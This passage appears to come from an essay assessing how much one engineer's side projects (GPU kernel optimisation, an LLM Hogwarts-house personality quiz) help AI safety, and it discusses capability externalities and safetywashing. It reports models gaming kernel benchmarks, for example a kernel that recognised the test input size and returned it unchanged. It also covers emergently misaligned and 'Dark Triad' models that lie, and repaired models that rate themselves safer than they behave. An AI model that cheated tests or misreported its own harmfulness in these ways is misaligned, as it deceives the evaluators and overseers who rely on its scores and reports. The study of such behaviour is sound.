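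But he was close to a project with a safety question. He already had a reference program, a way to time alternatives, an estimate of the best possible speed and one kernel written by a model. He could have given the same program to five models and recorded how close each came to that speed and whether any of them cheated. A single famous puzzle is poor evidence about a model's general ability, but the results would at least have been about AI systems, and an organisation like METR could have used them to design a better test.

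### Making safety experiments cheaper

The user here is a safety team with more experiments than it can afford to run. METR estimated that paying o3-mini to optimise a model is worthwhile if the model will run for more than about 27 hours on an H100. At a speed-up of 1.81, a 27-hour job would finish in about 15 hours, which implies that the optimisation costs about as much as 12 hours of H100 time. A team with a 100-hour experiment would save about 45 hours of running time, or about 33 hours after subtracting the cost of the optimisation.

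That estimate is an average over benchmark tasks, and METR didn't test it on safety experiments, many of which would gain less. A team that sends questions to a company's model over the internet, as people often do for behavioural tests, can't change the kernels. Even a team that runs its own models may spend most of its time on something else. If the kernel takes up 40 per cent of an experiment's time, making it twice as fast saves only 20 per cent of the total.

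Fused kernels are fast partly because they never write intermediate results to main memory, but interpretability researchers often want to look at those results. FlashAttention, for example, avoids storing the full table of how strongly each word in a text attends to every other. A researcher studying that table needs a slower program or a specially modified kernel.

The missing step is to find a particular team with a slow experiment. An engineer who found one could have a good theory of impact and could measure the benefit within days. The Game of Life code doesn't help because no safety experiment uses it.

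### Catching models that cheat

Developers often train models by rewarding them for high scores on automatically graded tasks. If a model can get a high score by cheating, training may teach it to cheat. Kernels are a good place to study this because the scoring looks foolproof. The output is either right or wrong, and a clock measures the speed.

Zhang and colleagues describe a task that asked for a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, but all the test inputs were positive. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned it unchanged, for an apparent speed-up of 374 times. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found that some entries in live contests manipulated the timer and others recorded speeds that no chip could reach. They built a checking system, KernelGuard, to catch such entries.

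An engineer who can work out a kernel's shortest possible runtime can more easily spot these cheats, but the calculation can also mislead. A checker who trusted Newgas's original minimum of 1.4 milliseconds would have accused him of cheating when he honestly reached 0.68. Li and colleagues likewise dropped a score based on hardware limits because some legitimate kernels used better algorithms and beat the supposed limit.

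Automated checkers make this kind of mistake too. METR has run a public challenge in which people write a fast kernel and Claude reviews it for cheating. In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a participant describes adding a standard setting that overlaps loading data with computing. Claude's written review called the kernel legitimate, yet the system marked it as cheating and barred it from the leaderboard. This is one person's account of one error, so we can't infer from it how often such errors happen.

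Better detection of cheating would be useful to people who run tests and people who train models on them, but there is still no evidence that what they learn from kernels carries over to other tasks. Cheating is possible on other tasks too. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 command-line tasks for AI agents and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16 per cent. A checker that recognises impossible memory speeds would not help with most of those. General methods, such as hidden tests with unusual inputs, are more likely to transfer.

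### Checking what chips are doing

Suppose several countries agreed to limit the training of very powerful models. Inspectors would want to know whether a data centre was serving customers, as its owner claimed, or secretly training a new model. They might compare the declared work with the number of chips, which would require knowing how much work a chip can do.

Kernel optimisation can greatly reduce the number of chips a company needs to serve its customers. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes tuning vLLM, a widely used library for running language models, for one model on AMD's chips. Output per chip rose from 109.1 to 342.4 tokens (pieces of text) a second, 3.14 times the original rate. With a similar speedup, a company could declare that it needed 3,140 chips for its customers, serve them with 1,000, and use the other 2,140 for a forbidden training run. An inspector who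 understood kernels would be more likely to detect this.

This link is the most speculative of the four. The user is an inspectorate that governments would first have to create and admit to private data centres. Its methods would also have to work against a company that disguised its work, whereas the vLLM engineers reported theirs openly. Their figures show that counting chips alone could mislead an inspector, but not that anyone can reliably tell training from ordinary use. An engineer could start by running both kinds of work on one machine, trying to make them look alike, and asking a colleague to tell them apart.

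### Who else benefits from a faster kernel

Faster kernels reduce the cost of training and running any model, whatever its purpose. Newgas's Game of Life code has practically no such effect, because nobody trains models with it and it doesn't use the kind of arithmetic that most neural networks depend on. His posts could help a reader learn to write kernels, but the methods are standard.

An improvement to a popular library, by contrast, can benefit everyone who uses it. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that a single change to vLLM raised the peak output of one model on AMD's chips by a factor of 7.7. The change corrected a fault in how the library handled that model on those chips, so most improvements will be far smaller. But if a library runs on 100,000 chips, making it 2 per cent faster lets people do the same work with about 2,000 fewer. If safety researchers use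 1 per cent of the chips, they gain the equivalent of about 20 and everyone else gains about 1,980.

METR estimated that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. In a footnote, it reasoned that such kernels often cut data-centre costs by 30 per cent and could therefore save tens of billions. These estimates are very rough, and one engineer's share of the worldwide total would normally be tiny. It would be smaller still if a company would have made the same improvement a month later. An engineer who wants to help safety researchers can largely avoid this problem by speeding up a tool that mainly those researchers use, such as one for recording a model's internal activity.

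### Whether kernel skill is still scarce

In January 2026, *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* described using language models to write kernels as a young field with unreliable tests. Evidence since then suggests that writing the code is becoming much less of a bottleneck.

In May 2026, a team from the University of Washington won prizes in a kernel contest with 245 submissions. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote every line of the team's kernels. For one entry, people suggested what to try next, often in a single sentence, but it finished behind an entry that the agents produced without this help.

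Companies report similar progress. SemiAnalysis recounts how Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the software that runs Anthropic's models working on AMD chips. In November, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reported Anthropic's claim that its model had cut part of the move to AMD chips from up to 12 months to about three days and had written almost all the kernels itself. Anthropic is describing its own product, and the claim covers one stage of running one model, but it is consistent with the contest result and Astra's lead over expert code.

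All five models still did better when Li and colleagues gave them written advice drawn from expert designs. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 1.38 to 2.31, almost level with the experts, and even Astra rose from 2.68 to 3.33. Most of Astra's gain came from advice about the algorithm, such as replacing repeated work on a large matrix with work on a smaller one. But Li and colleagues took the advice from existing kernels, so an agent with access to the same libraries might have found some of it unaided.

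Writing kernels quickly is therefore becoming a less scarce skill than choosing an algorithm, deciding what counts as a correct result and noticing when a speed is implausibly high. An aspiring research engineer can still learn a lot by writing one kernel by hand and calculating how fast it could run, but writing a second or third would probably do little to improve her chance of getting a job.

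## Personality tests for language models as a test case

The Harry Potter quiz's relevance to AI safety depends on what a model's answers to a questionnaire reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers have studied this for several years, and most of their results count against tests like the quiz.

### Turning answers into a score

To give a model a personality test, a researcher shows it a statement such as "I am the life of the party" and asks for a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). She repeats this for every statement and combines the answers for each trait into a score. She can then compare the model's scores with those of people who took the same test.

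Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, did this with 18 models. They needed many respondents to check the test statistically, so they varied the prompt. They combined 50 short self-descriptions (one mentions keeping a saltwater aquarium) with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of listing the possible answers. Each of the 1,250 combinations stood in for one person. With 419 statements from two personality tests and 11 related questionnaires, each model gave 523,750 answers. They presented each statement separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

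The quiz was much smaller, with only 20 answers to each question. In BorisTheBrave's results, six of the 17 models came out as Ravenclaw in every simulated run. The three models sorted most often into Hufflepuff, the house of the loyal and hard-working, came from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which fits his remark that the differences didn't follow companies. He wrote that only Claude 3 Opus favoured Gryffindor, the house of the brave, but his table puts it narrowly in Ravenclaw, by 50.6 to 48.7 per cent.

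Reporting only how often each house wins discards a lot of information. A model gets 100 per cent for Ravenclaw whether it always finishes one point ahead or 20. The problem is worst for Slytherin, the house that readers treated as a warning sign. Thirteen of the 17 models scored 0.0 per cent for Slytherin, so the quiz could not rank them by how close they came to that result.

### Why use a test made for people?

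Newgas had hoped for a human baseline and a map of the models' own personalities, but his post contains no human results. A comparison with people might not have been sound anyway. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers fit and check a test's questions and scoring on a particular human population, and that the scores can lose their meaning outside it. A person who agrees that she is talkative is summarising years of conversations, but a model has no comparable memories, so it may arrive at the same answer in a different way.

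The Myers-Briggs test, which Newgas had planned to use first, has well-known weaknesses even when people take it. It sorts respondents into two groups on each of four scales, but many score near the middle, where a small change in their answers gives them a different letter. If someone has an 85 per cent chance of getting the same letter again on each scale, their chance of getting all four again is 0.85⁴, or about 52 per cent. The cut-offs also put nearly identical people into different types.

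Academic psychologists generally prefer the Big Five, which scores people on a continuous scale for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). According to *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), long-term studies have found that these scores help predict people's careers, divorces and deaths.

Personality tests are much worse at predicting what someone will do on a particular occasion. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour in people at rarely more than 0.20. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) So even a test that works well for people might poorly predict whether a model will deceive a particular user.

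### Do the scores stay the same?

A test is reliable if it gives the same score when a researcher repeats or rewords it. The quiz does fairly well on repetition. When Newgas reran it on the model with extra training on bad medical advice, the results varied somewhat but moved in the same general direction.

Larger studies also find that models answer consistently if they have had instruction tuning, which trains a system that merely continues text to follow requests. Serapio-García and colleagues measured whether a model's answers to different statements about the same trait agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM model averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The untuned version of the same size scored between −0.55 and 0.67, depending on the trait.

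Rewording the questions is a harder test. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He put each question to each model 30 times, and the scores were very stable. But ranking the models by their responses to direct statements gave an order unrelated to ranking them by their responses to short scenarios with four options, with an average correlation of −0.07. The Harry Potter quiz would need a similar check, because a model's house could depend on the question format as much as on the model.

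### Do they measure the trait?

A test is valid if its score reflects the trait it is named after, and a reliable test can still be invalid. Serapio-García and colleagues checked validity by comparing models' scores on two Big Five tests that psychologists had developed in different ways. The average correlation between the two tests' scores for the same trait was 0.90 for GPT-4o. For the largest Llama 2 model, it was zero before instruction tuning and about 0.8 afterwards.

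The study also tested whether the scores were related to other characteristics as they are in people. Agreeable people are less aggressive, for example, and in the larger models higher agreeableness was associated with lower aggression. However, aggression and all the other outside characteristics in this part of the study were also measured by questionnaire. A model that has learned how agreeable people describe themselves could answer all of these questionnaires consistently and still behave aggressively. The study is good evidence that instruction-tuned models can maintain a coherent self-description, but Newgas's argument requires more than that.

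Serapio-García and colleagues went beyond questionnaires in one respect, reporting that assigning a model a personality in its prompt affected the social media posts it wrote. But writing in a requested style is much closer to filling in a questionnaire than to deciding whether to lie to someone.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how an invalid test could do harm. A developer releases a model because it scored low on a test of sexism, and the model goes on to discriminate against women. Developers are unlikely to base a release on a model's Hogwarts house. But anyone who proposed Slytherin as a warning sign would first have to show that assignment to that house measures cunning or ambition, and Newgas's post offers no evidence that it does, even in people.

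### Do they forecast behaviour?

For safety, it matters most that a test predicts how a model will behave. A questionnaire that measured no recognisable trait would still be useful if its scores predicted which models would deceive people.

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-control, then tested their behaviour. In one task, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, was told that the user disagreed, and could then change its answer. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that studies of people would suggest, about what chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable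 greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to the user.

One possible explanation is that the Big Five is too broad. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with 11 models and four tasks by adding questions about the exact behaviour in each task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. Only 3 of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of the three were in the wrong direction. Answers to the specific questions correlated much more strongly with behaviour, averaging 0.40 on three of the tasks.

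Much of that success depended on the model's own answers still being in the conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the correlation for giving in to users fell from 0.47 to −0.07. For honesty, which they measured by how well a model judged its own accuracy, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a clear positive link overall. A company would normally test a model in one conversation and customers would use it in others, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

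These correlations also compare each model with itself under different settings, whereas a safety team usually wants to know which of several models is more dangerous. Contreras compared different models with each other by collecting 2,500 responses from his 25 models and having 151 people rate a sample of the responses. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Only wordiness correlated much, at 0.40, and even that could have been due to chance.

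Contreras's questions were about chatbots, so questions written for people can't explain his result. Matching the questions closely to the behaviour doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models on scenarios built from the questionnaire statements themselves, and the models' self-descriptions still predicted their choices poorly.

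The behavioural tests could be at fault instead. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that many of them have no proven connection to the trait they are meant to measure, or are questionnaires in another form. Contreras's ratings weren't perfectly reliable either, which by his estimate capped the correlations he could have found at between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. But 0.09 is too far below those limits for imperfect ratings to explain most of the gap.

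All of these studies used models whose developers had not set out to make them harmful. If the models differed only slightly in the ways that matter for safety, a questionnaire would have had little to detect. Research on models with much larger differences gives self-reports a better chance of detecting them.

### Research on character that starts from a harm

Emergent misalignment happens when developers train a model on a narrow task and it becomes harmful in unrelated situations. The threat model is that a company gives a model extra training on its own data without noticing that the data contain insecure code or false answers, and the resulting model gives customers dangerous advice on other subjects.

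Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied whether models could report such a change. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage. They measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, counting the worst of ten responses to each. They also had the models rate themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher means more harmful.

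| Version | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, the correlation between the two measures was 0.79. This is far higher than anything Contreras found, probably because the versions differed so much and the questions were directly about harm. The result is also less reliable than it looks, because the 15 versions come from three closely related models and GPT-4.1 itself scored the responses.

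The third row of the table is the most worrying. After the corrective training, the trivia models rated themselves as nearly harmless but still gave many harmful responses. A company that relied on the self-rating would have concluded that the training had worked.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a stranger connection between self-descriptions and behaviour. Training the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned version made it misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than the version that wrote them. Self-descriptions from the original model had no similar effect. Something in the misaligned version's text was evidently connected to misalignment, but it may not have been the content, because models can pass on traits through data on unrelated subjects.

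Readers of the quiz came close to this kind of research. One commenter on BorisTheBrave's post suggested training a model to become Slytherin and measuring whether it became misaligned. Another pointed to a public collection of models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. Newgas got the model trained on bad medical advice from that collection, and he reported that the change was small and not what he had expected.

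Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) did something very like the first suggestion in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The researchers made 56 variants of seven models by training them on answers to personality questionnaires. They trained the Machiavellian variants on only 36 statements, each paired with the most manipulative answer.

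Lulla and colleagues then gave the variants new questionnaires and moral dilemmas. In dilemmas where both the usual moral rules and a comparison of the consequences count against doing harm, the original models approved of the harmful act 22 per cent of the time and the Machiavellian variants 54 per cent. Variants with all three traits told selfish lies on about 48 per cent of opportunities, up from 34. So training a model on questionnaire answers can affect its choices elsewhere, at least in short written scenarios that ask for a numerical answer. This doesn't show that a questionnaire can detect a model that became deceptive in some other way.

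Persona vectors let researchers look for a trait inside a model instead of asking about it. The method, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language. A researcher uses it to produce some responses that show the trait and others that don't, records the model's internal activity for both, and subtracts one average from the other:

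persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

She can then monitor how far the model's activity moves in this direction while it works. She can also add a multiple of the vector to strengthen the trait, or subtract one to suppress it, much as Newgas tried to do with capital letters in Uppishcase. This is a more direct way to study his idea that a model moves among personalities. Researchers have extracted a vector for each end of the Big Five scales. However, the method requires access to the model's internals and has its own validity problem. A vector for deception might respond whenever the model discusses deception, so a researcher would still need to check it on cases in which the model deceives someone.

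The quiz isn't tied to a harm it could help prevent, and it has no measure of behaviour to compare the scores with. Vaugrante and colleagues had both, as well as a set of models that differed in how harmful they were. A company could use their results to decide whether to hold back a newly trained model. When Newgas tested the bad-advice model, he had a relevant harm and one pair of models to compare, but he didn't measure how either model behaved.

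### An experiment with 40 variants

The quiz could become safety research if someone tested whether it identifies models that deceive people or help them do harm. The result might be useful to companies that retrain models on their own data and want a cheap check before release.

A researcher could start with eight open models and make five versions of each: the original, one trained on bad medical advice, one on insecure code, one on sound medical advice, and one misaligned and then repaired. The version trained on sound advice would show whether test scores change after any extra training. She should not train any of the models on personality questionnaires, since that would teach them how to answer the test.

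She would give all 40 variants the quiz in several wordings, with the answers in random order, and record the points for each house instead of only the winner. She should also commit to Slytherin points as her predictor before seeing any results. If she tried all four houses and kept the best, she would probably find a correlation by chance.

Next, she would measure deception and harmful compliance in new conversations. For deception, she could have each variant play a car dealer who knows that a car has faulty brakes and earns more by selling it, then count how often the variant denied the fault. For harmful compliance, she could make 100 dangerous requests of each variant and count how many it fulfilled. People who didn't know which variant had written a response should check a sample of the scores, because using only AI raters could mislead her. On one trait in Contreras's study, models'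 self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other AI models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

She also needs something simple to compare the quiz with. She could ask each variant directly how harmful it is, as Vaugrante and colleagues did, or give it 20 harmful requests that don't appear in the main test. Both are about as cheap to run as the quiz and much easier to justify to a company.

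Suppose the correlation between Slytherin points and harmful behaviour turned out to be 0.5. To find the 95 per cent interval, statisticians first convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.549

With 40 variants, the standard error is 1/√(40 − 3), or 0.164. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.227 to 0.871. Converted back to correlations, these limits are about 0.22 and 0.70, so the true link could be weak or strong.

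Even this is optimistic, because it treats the 40 variants as independent, and five versions of the same model are probably very similar. If they were so alike that the researcher effectively had only eight cases, the interval would run from −0.32 to 0.89. She should therefore check, for each model, whether a rule based on the other seven also works for its five versions.

A correlation of 0.5 could also be useless if the simple check does better. Imagine that the correlation between the 20 harmful requests and behaviour on the main test is 0.7, and that their correlation with the quiz is 0.6. The requests alone account for 0.7², or 49 per cent, of the variation in harmful behaviour. The two together account for:

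(0.5² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.50

The quiz adds a single percentage point, so a company would have no reason to run it.

### When to use the quiz and when to stop

The researcher should decide before she begins which results would count as a success. One reasonable standard is a correlation of at least 0.32 between quiz scores and harmful behaviour after she accounts for the simple check. With 40 variants, that is roughly the smallest correlation whose confidence interval excludes zero. The result should also hold for models she left out when fitting the rule and in a second set of 40 variants.

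Even then, a company should use the quiz only to choose which models need longer tests, never to clear a model with a low Slytherin score. As readers of the post joked, a capable Slytherin might hide that it is one. The researcher could test this by training some variants in the second set to appear harmless while still deceiving. If those variants get low scores, the quiz detects only models that don't try to hide.

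She could end the project early if different wordings of the quiz rank the variants differently, which she would know before running any behavioural tests. She should also stop if the correlation is near zero. With 40 variants, the confidence interval would then run from about −0.31 to 0.31, which rules out a correlation strong enough to be much use for screening. She should also stop if asking the models directly works just as well as the quiz.

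A correlation of 0.3 would be harder to interpret, because the interval would run from just below zero to 0.56. She might test one more set of variants, but she should decide in advance to stop there, so that she doesn't keep collecting data until she gets the answer she wants.

The quiz would probably fail. In the one pair of models Newgas compared, harmful training mainly made Ravenclaw more likely. A negative result would also add little to what people can learn from Contreras or from Han and colleagues. The same 40 variants would be more useful for testing direct self-ratings, which a company might trust. Vaugrante and colleagues found that some repaired models rated themselves as far safer than they were, and nobody can tell from one family of models how often that happens.

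## Side effects on AI capabilities

A theory of impact is incomplete if it counts only the harm a project prevents. Work meant for safety can also make AI systems more able or cheaper to build, which may bring dangerous systems sooner. What matters is the net figure:

net benefit = harm prevented − harm added through faster or cheaper capabilities

Suppose a new training method halves the rate at which coding agents write dangerous flaws, but also makes the agents so useful that companies give them three times as much work. The agents would then write 1.5 times as many dangerous flaws as before, even though each line of code is less likely to contain one.

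### Improving the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika call these side effects capabilities externalities, but they don't claim that capabilities are bad in themselves. A more intelligent model can avoid accidents that a weaker one would cause, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it, so greater intelligence has a mixed effect on safety.

One proposal is that safety researchers should improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway as models became more capable. To check this, a researcher measures how her method affects both a safety goal, such as noticing unusual inputs, and a general ability, such as recognising images. Suppose that among ordinary image models, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point on a safety test. A method that adds four points of accuracy and three points of safety has then improved safety by only one point more than ordinary progress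 would have. A more cautious researcher would look for a method that raised the safety score without changing accuracy.

Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study the problems of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this. Other people will advance capabilities anyway, and safety researchers can use the results when they arrive. This is a good answer if waiting does little harm.

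The balance also compares test scores rather than amounts of harm. The imaginary method improved the balance by a point, but it could still have increased risk if the four points of accuracy were dangerous enough. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They suggest adjusting such rates for how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those for hateful or toxic content. These rates differ by less than three points, but people ask for hateful content nearly three times as often, so the model would comply with requests for it about six times as often as with requests about self-harm. Even the adjusted rates don't measure how much harm each answer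 does.

### The safetywashing test

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a company can raise its score by building a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for benchmarks that allow this. The study, which Hendrycks co-wrote, extends his earlier proposal from individual methods to benchmarks.

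They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale, with an average of zero and a variance of one. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

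Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next, they arranged each safety benchmark's scores so that higher meant safer, then correlated the models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking by capabilities score. They called correlations below 0.40 low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82.

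| Benchmark or measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its refusals | −0.31 |
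| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less ruthlessly in adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Comparing scores with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, gave similar results for most benchmarks. Benchmarks on the same subject could differ greatly. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations on ETHICS but behaved somewhat worse in MACHIAVELLI's games. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure a benchmark's correlation with capability instead of arguing about which topics sound like safety.

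Calibration is the clearest example of how this happens. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, where lower is better. For answers that are either right or wrong, a model with confidence *c* and accuracy *a* gets:

Brier score = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Among the chat models, Brier score results had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

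Ren and colleagues suggest that work gets mislabelled as safety research because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and readers tend to assume that anything from a safety team qualifies. Readers could easily make the same assumption about a MATS fellow's side projects, although Newgas was open about how little he expected from his.

### What the correlation depends on

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of their study, raised several objections. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. A correlation between the two could therefore reflect the history of AI development, and a benchmark's designer could lower it by choosing models that had received unusually heavy safety training. One of the researchers called the correlations a practical starting point but agreed that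 they might not hold for future models. TruthfulQA scores, for instance, had seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models.

Successful safety research could produce a high correlation. If every leading company adopts a method that makes models more honest, the most capable models will also be the most honest. Ren and colleagues would welcome this, because safety researchers could then move on to problems that progress in capabilities doesn't solve. So a high correlation is a reason to doubt that a problem needs more work, but it doesn't prove that earlier work on it was safetywashing.

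The correlation also doesn't measure how much the scores vary. If the weakest model scores 70 and the strongest 71, the rankings might match perfectly, yet nobody could advertise a one-point gain as a breakthrough. A benchmark that gave out points at random would pass the test, so a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how unstable these results can be. They studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Among the first nine models they tested, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. For the same 20 models, a score that gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records had a correlation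 of 0.71 with MMLU. Changing the models or the scoring could have led them to the opposite conclusion about the benchmark.

R-Judge also has a flaw that a correlation with capability wouldn't reveal. A program that called every record unsafe would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main metric. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

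Researchers still rely on the 2024 finding. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites it as a reason not to trust fixed tests, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) takes the study as the closest model for its own audit of claims about AI's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of two problems besides safetywashing. Companies and governments partly base release decisions on evaluations whose quality varies greatly, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The correlation test is useful for finding one kind of bad benchmark if its users report which models and scores they chose.

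### Why a project or a person can't take the test

Ren and colleagues' test requires a score for each of many models. The Game of Life project involved no AI system, so it produced no such scores. The quiz did, and someone could rank the 17 models by how likely it was to place them in Ravenclaw, then compare this with their capabilities. A high correlation would suggest that more capable models give more studious answers, but it wouldn't help determine whether Newgas had sped up AI by asking the questions.

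Testing whether a benchmark correlates with capability shows what the benchmark measures, but side effects on capabilities depend on what people do with a piece of work. A researcher can run a benchmark that closely tracks capability without making any model more capable. She can also discover a cheaper way to train models while working on a safety problem whose benchmark has no correlation with capability.

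The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose fit better because they apply to methods. If Uppishcase had worked, Newgas could have measured whether models obeyed prohibitions more often and whether they also did better on ordinary tasks. Companies would probably have used the finer control over system prompts to improve their products. Uppishcase was therefore the side project most likely to have had an externality, as well as the one with the best claim to direct value.

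For a person, the comparable question is how much safety work and how much capabilities work she will do because of her training. A researcher would have to follow people's careers to answer it, and no benchmark can replace that.

### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument about a capability externality concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then train the language model to give answers the second model rates highly. Researchers who cared about safety did much of the early work on RLHF because they wanted AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

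Hendrycks and Mazeika cited this research as an example of an externality in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argued that people prefer answers from smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences about tasks like writing code can amount to making it generally more intelligent. The high correlation for MT-Bench is consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show how much RLHF sped up AI.

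In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers needed to get a basic method working before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising a model whose answers people can't easily check. Several proposals for solving them use the same components as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too hard.

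He thought this side effect was small. In his view, training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, which companies would have adopted anyway once it mattered commercially. Safety researchers were also a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed it up. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is about three days. He also expected that holding back would have made later progress faster and more abrupt, cancelling most of the time gained.

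In the strongest reply, a commenter pointed to ChatGPT, which had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and, in the commenter's view, had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact and valued that impact at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The only other company that had built a comparable system for RLHF was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. That made it harder to believe that someone else would soon have done the same work.

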